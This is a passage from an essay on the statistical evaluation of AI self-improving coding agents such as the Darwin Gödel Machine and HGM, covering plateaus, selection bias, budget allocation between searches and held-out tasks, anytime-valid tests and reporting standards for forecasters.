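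Theory doesn't help much with the timing either. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that with a fixed ceiling, total gains can't exceed the remaining room, so they must eventually shrink toward zero. It adds that a scaffold can keep expanding while its performance levels off, if each addition helps less than the one before. Linear growth on a percentage scale therefore has to end. At DGM's average pace, an agent at 50% would reach 100% in 133 more rounds, but we can't tell from this argument whether the slowdown would come at round 90 or round 200.

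### Choosing the break by eye

A claim that progress slowed after round 46 often starts with someone noticing a bend in the plot. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for choosing that point after seeing the data. Suppose a search has 40 working candidates and the average gain per edit never changes. An analyst picks the point where gains seem to drop the most, excluding the first and last six candidates, and compares the edits before and after it. By a standard approximation, the analyst will find a significant change about 30% of the time with a nominal 5% test. Bringing the false-alarm rate back to 5% requires a difference of close to 3 standard errors instead of 1.96.

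Fixing the split before looking at the scores, for instance at the halfway point, is simpler. A program can also shuffle the order of the parent-to-child score changes thousands of times, find the largest break in each shuffled sequence, and count how often it is at least as large as the largest break in the real sequence. Shuffling the scores instead of the changes would be misleading because children inherit most of their parents' ability.

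Neither method corrects for the luck in a record score. If the split comes right after a record, the later agents will look disappointing by comparison, so the record holder needs to be rescored first.

### Do DGM's gains taper off without self-improvement?

Zhang and colleagues say that when the starting agent makes every edit, the agents improve at first, but the gains "taper off quickly". They attribute this to the lack of self-improvement. Their evidence is the progress plot of one SWE-bench search, whose best agent reached 39.0%, well below any plausible ceiling.

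The first step of the procedure suggests that the fixed editor's search may have flattened because fewer of its edits produced working agents. Rong He found that the share that did fell from 42% in the first half of the search to 23% in the second, or from about 17 of 40 to 9 of 40. In the full DGM, it rose from 43% to 55%. If the scores of the fixed editor's 26 working candidates were random draws from one unchanging distribution, there would be a 65% chance (17/26) that the best was among the first 17. Even a completely flat second half would therefore not show that the candidates had become less promising.

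The fall from 17 to 9 is only 1.9 standard errors, but the comparison across both benchmarks is stronger evidence. For each additional 10 points in the parent's score, the fixed editor's odds of producing a working child fell by about 61%. The self-editing agents showed no such decline, and the difference between the two trends was 4.2 standard errors. The starting agent seems to have had more trouble editing its descendants as they grew less like it. Edits from the same search aren't fully independent, so the 4.2 figure probably overstates the certainty.

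There is less evidence that, among edits that work, those made by self-editing agents are better. On SWE-bench, the average score change from parent to child was +1.1 points in the full DGM and −0.7 with the fixed editor. The difference of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.8, calculated from the published standard deviations. The true difference could easily be zero, but it could also be 5 points, which would matter a great deal over 80 rounds.

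Rong He also simulated both searches on the assumption that working edits help and hurt equally on average. The simulations used each search's measured share of working candidates, spread of edit effects and noise, along with DGM's rules for choosing parents. The table compares the best scores:

| Version | Actual best score | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
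| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |

In the simulations, some edits help and selection builds on them, so this doesn't mean the gains were luck. But the model reproduces most of the gap between the two versions without assuming that better agents write better edits. Because the model's settings come from the same searches, the match shows that this explanation could account for most of the gap, but not that it is correct.

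Comparing one search of each version provides little evidence, because the simulated ranges imply a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between searches. It would take about 23 searches of each version to reliably detect the 7-point difference between the medians.

The taper claim is therefore plausible, but the best-supported cause is a shortage of working candidates. Avoiding that shortage could still be a benefit of self-improvement, since agents that edit themselves kept producing working candidates. The benefit is limited, though, because the share of working candidates started at 43% and so can rise by a factor of at most 2.3.

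One test is to continue the fixed-editor search until it has 41 working candidates, as many as the full DGM had. At the success rate of its later rounds, this would take about 67 more rounds and cost about $8,000. If the gains resumed, a shortage of candidates would explain much of the taper. If they didn't, the fixed editor may have run out of useful edits. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes a fixed-editor version of a successor to DGM, so the same counts could show whether the pattern holds in another system.

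### Would a longer DGM search gain more?

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a flat stretch is a genuine plateau. Rong He found that the average score change from parent to child fell by 2.1 points per ten generations (p = 0.03), which may be a sign of slowing. If each generation contains the two edits that DGM makes in parallel on SWE-bench, the fitted trend reaches zero around generation 50, and the typical edit after that would have lowered the score.

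Part of this decline may be an artifact. Later parents tend to have high measured scores, which are partly luck, and their children don't inherit that luck. In the raw data, a parent that scored 10 points higher than another had a child that scored only 6.5 points higher, so its measured change was 3.5 points worse. Rong He removed this effect by measuring the parent's quality and the change on separate halves of the tasks. The change was then 1.5 points worse, and the interval included zero. The published trend over generations has no similar check.

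A search's score can also keep rising when its average edit does harm, as long as some edits help and the search selects them. DGM's edits seem varied enough for this. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. The standard deviation of the edits' true effects would be about 6.4 points if the noise is as low as in the version without an archive, or about 4.4 points if it is as high as in the Qwen3-32B runs.

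Other systems offer only indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues say that simple search strategies "tend to plateau" as tasks become more complex and the search space grows, but they don't show curves that test this. Their HGM search, with 8,000 evaluations, raised an agent from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. So a search that starts above DGM's final score can still make progress, though HGM used a newer model and a different method.

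*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) tested 65 scaffolds on a set of code-repair tasks. The best solved 4.0% more tasks than the baseline, while all 65 together solved up to 58.0% more. This may mean a better scaffold could combine their strengths, but 65 scaffolds also get many more chances to solve a task by luck than one does.

The direct test is to continue DGM from its archive. Another 80 rounds would take about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They would have to use the same models, because a newer model could raise the score by itself. One flat continuation wouldn't be enough to establish a plateau. If the true gains varied between continuations with a standard deviation of 5 points, we would need about eight continuations, at a total cost of about $176,000, to have a good chance of ruling out an average gain of 5 points.

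## What to run and report so that forecasters can use the curve

Few groups could spend $176,000 to find out whether one search has reached a plateau. Much cheaper additions can still make a published curve useful to a forecaster, who wants to know how much better the final agent really is, how uncertain that gain is, whether progress is slowing, and whether the gain carries over to other tasks. A best-so-far plot answers these questions poorly:

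| What a forecaster needs | What a best-so-far plot shows | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The true gain of an agent chosen by a stated rule | A gain that luck and reused tasks have inflated | Fresh scores for the first and final agents on unused tasks |
| The uncertainty of that gain | Nothing about other searches | Several complete searches, with results for each task |
| Whether the rate is changing | The rounds in which records occurred | Fresh scores for agents from preset rounds |
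| Whether the gain carries over | Nothing | Scores on other projects and benchmarks |

The choice of final agent needs a stated rule because candidates often attempt different numbers of tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, every candidate attempts the same search tasks, so each method simply returns the candidate that solved the most, or the earliest of these if there is a tie.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), by Wang and colleagues, needs a more careful rule because some of its agents attempt only a few tasks. For each agent, the program calculates a success rate that the agent very probably exceeds, and it returns the agent with the highest such rate. The paper gives the setting as 1, which presumably means the first percentile of the Bayesian estimate. On that reading, an agent that solved 5 of 5 tasks gets 46% and one that solved 40 of 60 gets 52%, so HGM would return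 the second, even though the first solved a higher percentage of its tasks.

### Dividing a budget between searches, tasks and attempts

Suppose a group runs S searches and then scores the first and final agents of each search on the same n held-out tasks, with k attempts per task. The variance of the mean gain is roughly

σ_b²/S + σ_t²/n + 2σ_a²/(S × n × k)

- σ_b is the standard deviation of the true gain between searches.
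- σ_t is the standard deviation of the average true gain between tasks. Some tasks benefit more from a better scaffold than others.
- σ_a is the typical luck in one attempt. The 2 is there because both agents' scores contain it.

(The formula leaves out the tendency of different searches to help with different tasks. That would add a term that shrinks with both S and n.)

Extra searches don't reduce the middle term, because they all use the same tasks. If σ_t is 30 points, even a thousand searches scored on the same 60 tasks would leave a standard error of about 3.9 points. With 300 tasks it would be 1.7.

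DGM is an example of how the formula can guide spending. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a SWE-bench search costs about $22,000 and that running 60 tasks costs $350, or $5.83 per attempt. DGM used 200 of the 500 tasks. Scoring the first and final agents once on each of the other 300 would take 600 attempts and cost about $3,500, or 16% of the search cost. This estimate uses 2025 prices and ignores the higher running costs of DGM's better agents.

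The next table compares ways to spend about $100,000, with the cheapest design in the first row. It assumes that σ_b is 6 points and σ_t is 30, which are only plausible guesses, and that σ_a is 31, which matches the Qwen3-32B runs.

| Searches | Held-out tasks | Attempts per task | Cost | Standard error of the mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | $25,500 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 300 | 22 | $99,000 | 6.3 points |
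| 3 | 300 | 3 | $97,500 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | $102,000 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 300 | 1 | $102,000 | 3.7 points |

Spending almost all the extra money on attempts barely improves the estimate, because one search isn't enough to measure how much searches differ. The last two designs use the same number of attempts, but the one that spreads them over more tasks gives a noticeably better estimate.

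For a fixed set of held-out tasks, the best number of attempts per task is

k = √((2σ_a²/n)/σ_b² × cost of a search/cost of scoring both agents once)

With DGM's costs and 300 tasks, this comes to 1.1. If σ_b were 3 points instead of 6, it would be 2.1. One or two attempts are therefore enough when searches are this expensive, and any leftover money is better spent on another search.

A group that can afford only one search would still benefit from the $3,500 test. It would measure the gain of that particular agent with a standard error of about 3.1 points, without selection bias or test-set reuse. The results would need careful interpretation because the 200 search tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. A smaller gain on the unused tasks could mean that the edits work best on the search tasks themselves or on Django in general. Reporting results for the unused Django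 and Sphinx tasks separately from those for the nine new projects would help to distinguish these explanations.

To see whether progress is slowing, the group can also score the agent that its rule would have returned at round 40, for another $1,750. The difference between the gains in the two halves of the search would have a standard error of 4.4 points, so the test would reliably detect a difference of about 12 points, such as gains of 21 and then 9. With four attempts per task for all three agents, it would detect a difference of about 6 points, but the scoring would cost $21,000, nearly as much as the search.

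### Testing promising agents more often

DGM scores its children in fixed stages. HGM instead uses Thompson sampling to choose, after each result, which agent attempts another task. For each agent with tasks left, it draws a random success rate from Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), where s and f are the agent's numbers of successes and failures. The agent with the highest draw gets the next task.

Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, B has solved 30 of 60, and C has solved none of 5. A gets the next task about 70% of the time, B gets it most of the remaining time, and C gets it about 1% of the time. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it still occasionally gets a task and can recover from a bad start.

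As the search uses up its budget, HGM narrows these distributions by multiplying both parameters of each Beta distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With a tenth of the budget left and the same records, A would get the next task about 95% of the time.

HGM picks parents in a similar way but pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. An agent that solved 12 of 30 tasks and whose descendants solved 70 of 120 would count as having solved 82 of 150. This gives the program more data for each choice, and an agent with a modest score can become a parent again if its descendants do well.

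Adaptive testing is a sensible way to find a good agent, but the scores it produces are hard to interpret. An agent that fails its first few tasks by bad luck may never get enough further attempts to correct its average. Two agents may also have attempted different tasks. Wang and colleagues found that running many attempts in parallel also makes agents with few completed results look better than they are, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Many agents succeeded on their first ten tasks, and their success rates then fell quickly. The effect had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

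A plot of the raw scores from such a search would therefore mix real differences with effects of the testing schedule. The remedy is to let the program test adaptively during the search, then score all the chosen agents on the same fixed set of held-out tasks.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a sample size chosen in advance. If an analyst tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. This mistake is tempting in self-improvement searches because results keep arriving and each new attempt costs money.

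Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and compares a parent with its child on tasks in random order, ignoring tasks that both solve or both fail. On each remaining task, the analyst bets 40% of the current money on the child. The money grows by 40% if the child solved the task and shrinks by 40% if the parent did.

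If the edit made no difference, the two outcomes are equally likely and the bets gain nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check the money after every task and stop as soon as it reaches $20, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

In the earlier example, the child won 10 tasks and the parent won 4. That would leave the analyst with $3.75, far too little to declare an improvement. With 20 wins to 7, the analyst would have $23, which is enough. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 27 such tasks would have needed 19 wins, so being free to stop early adds little to the number of wins needed here.

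A confidence interval that has to stay valid at every look can be much wider than an ordinary one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses such intervals to decide whether to accept changes to a scaffold. For paired results that can range from −1 to 1, its published formula gives a 95% interval of about ±42 points after 60 tasks and ±19 after 300. The ordinary paired interval in the earlier example was ±12 points on 60 tasks. Much of the extra width comes from assuming the worst possible noise, so methods that use the observed noise could give narrower intervals.

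A search that accepts many edits also has to divide its allowed chance of a false alarm among them. The paper's schedule divides a total of 5% over an unlimited series of confirmations, with 3.1% for the first, 0.6% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. In the betting version, a bet on the tenth edit would have to turn $1 into about $3,900 to confirm it.

The experiments used 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 51 of them from Django and Matplotlib. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 tasks, and a control with the same surrounding software but all the self-improvement methods switched off solved 29. With GLM 5.2, the totals were 28 and 24. The paper's abstract describes these as single-run results and leaves the variation between runs to future work.

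These experiments hardly test the idea of anytime-valid acceptance. The full system ran without the test that accepts or rejects scaffold edits, because each round of that test took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the other scheduled parts combined. When the test ran alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent had the same configuration as the control. The agent still solved 36 tasks, more than any other version.

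That run was an accidental no-change control. Two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, while the full system's lead over the control was only five. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* correctly treats the 36 as luck, because nothing had changed according to the event log. But luck could also explain the lead of five. The lead of four with GLM 5.2 is in the same direction, which is slight additional evidence of a real gain.

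### What to publish

The table below lists what a self-improvement study should publish, with DGM as the example.

| Item | Why a forecaster needs it | What DGM provides |
|---|---|---|
| All searches, including failed and preliminary ones | Reporting only the best searches exaggerates the typical gain | One SWE-bench search per version and a summary of three Polyglot searches; the paper mentions preliminary runs without giving their results |
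| Every candidate's result on every task | Allows paired comparisons and shows which tasks no agent solves | Public for the SWE-bench searches |
| Tasks and attempts behind each score | Determines the uncertainty of each point | One attempt at each of 10, 60 or 200 tasks |
| Stopping rule and rule for choosing the agent | Stopping after a lucky record makes a search look better | 80 rounds, then the highest score; the paper doesn't say when the authors chose 80 |
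| Model versions, settings and dates | A later repeat with a changed model would answer a different question | Model names and a temperature of 1.0, but no run dates |
| Fresh scores at preset rounds | Show the rate of progress without the luck in record scores | None |
| Held-out results | Separate general gains from gains on the search tasks | Tests on the other benchmark, and a full Polyglot score that includes the search tasks |
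| No-change control | Shows how far luck alone would raise the curve | None |
| Raw logs, patches and test environment | Let other people check the grading and investigate causes | Public, with some gaps |
| Cost | Allows comparisons at equal budgets | Estimates for a search and for 60 tasks |

The first item matters even if every published number is accurate. If σ_b is 6 points and a group runs three searches but publishes only the best, the expected gain in that search is about 5 points above the average. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many searches the group ran.

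DGM does well on several of the other items. Zhang and colleagues released their logs and patches, so other researchers could check the grading, compare children with their parents, and look for edits that damaged the records. Ding and colleagues made 11,574 test runs in about 69 container-hours (a container is an isolated test environment) without needing a new search.

The logs still have gaps. The recorded history conflicts with the staged threshold in the released code, so nobody can replay the search's intermediate decisions exactly. The archive also lacks the number of tasks submitted for the starting agents. That number would be useful because every gain depends on the starting score.

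Both gaps would be easy to avoid. Each time a program promotes or rejects a candidate, it can save the score, the number of tasks, the threshold and the code version. Later checks would be easier if it also saved the exact patch that reached the grader, the identity of the test environment and the version of the test list.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* is a good example of several parts of the table. It uses repeated runs and equal budgets, and it names dated model versions, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Other groups can also use the spread between its runs as a starting value for σ_b when planning their own.

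### How much one curve should change a forecast

A forecaster rarely gets everything in the table and may have only one curve with no held-out score. The reported gain is still informative, but accepting it unadjusted would be a mistake. A simple Bayesian update gives an estimate between the reported gain and what the forecaster expected before seeing the curve.

Let m be the forecaster's earlier estimate of the method's average gain on new tasks, and s the standard deviation that expresses how unsure that estimate was. Let e be the standard deviation of all the errors in the new evidence. The updated estimate is

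m + s²/(s² + e²) × (reported gain − expected inflation − m)

This uses the same weight as the shrinkage formula for choosing among candidates, but here it applies to a whole method.

Suppose a forecaster expects scaffold searches of this length to gain about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. One search then reports a gain of 30 points. The forecaster thinks that selection and reused tasks added about 5 points to this figure, with a standard deviation of 5, so the corrected gain is 25 points. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and variation between searches has a standard deviation of 6. Then e² is 25 + 16 + 36 = 77, and the weight on the corrected gain is 100/(100 + 77), or 0.56. The updated estimate is about 18.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6.

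The next search could still turn out quite differently. Adding the variation between searches gives a 90% interval of about 4 to 33 points for its true gain.

A rising curve can even lower the forecast. Suppose the search had reported a gain of only 9 points, and luck would probably add about 8, based on a no-change control. With the same errors, the estimate would fall from 10 points to about 5, while a reader who saw only the rising curve would probably have become more optimistic.

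Better data would narrow the estimate of the average gain more than it would narrow the forecast for a single search. Suppose four searches gain an average of 20 points on 300 held-out tasks, with the standard error of 3.7 from the budget table. The updated estimate would be about 19 points, close to the estimate from the single curve, but its standard deviation would fall from 6.6 to 3.5. The interval for the next search would still run from 7 to 30 points, because gains differ between searches.

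The answer also depends on the starting belief. If the forecaster had been less sure, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, the single 30-point curve would have raised the estimate to about 23. It helps to try several starting beliefs and report how much the answer changes. Two curves from the same search tasks and model should count for less than two independent ones, since they may share errors.

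All of this concerns benchmark scores. To predict the speed of AI research, forecasters also need to estimate how much a better coding scaffold helps with that work, and running more searches on SWE-bench won't provide that estimate.

### The case for publishing cheap runs

Strict requirements could do harm. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes about 23 searches with each if σ_b is 6 points. At DGM's price, the searches for one method alone would cost about $506,000. If journals or forecasters required this many searches, only a few wealthy companies could publish, and many interesting ideas would never be tested.

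A single search is also more useful when its data are public. DGM's logs have supported several later studies that cost far less than the search. Other people have also used the logs to estimate the noise and the share of broken candidates, which a group needs to know before planning a larger experiment. Even the accidental control with 36 solved tasks was informative, though the paper could easily have left it out.

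The main objection is that readers remember the rising line and forget the warning. Groups are also more likely to publish a search that worked, so a collection of honest single-run papers can still exaggerate how well self-improvement usually works. Groups would reduce this problem by publishing a short note on every search they start, including those that fail or run out of money.

I would therefore accept a single exploratory search if its authors label it as exploratory, publish the logs, and score the first and final agents on tasks the search did not use. Claims that one method beats another need repeated searches. Repeating them is also getting cheaper. Wang and colleagues put the cost of their experiments on three methods at about $5,000, less than a quarter of the price of one DGM search on SWE-bench. At that price, reporting only one score per method is much harder to justify.
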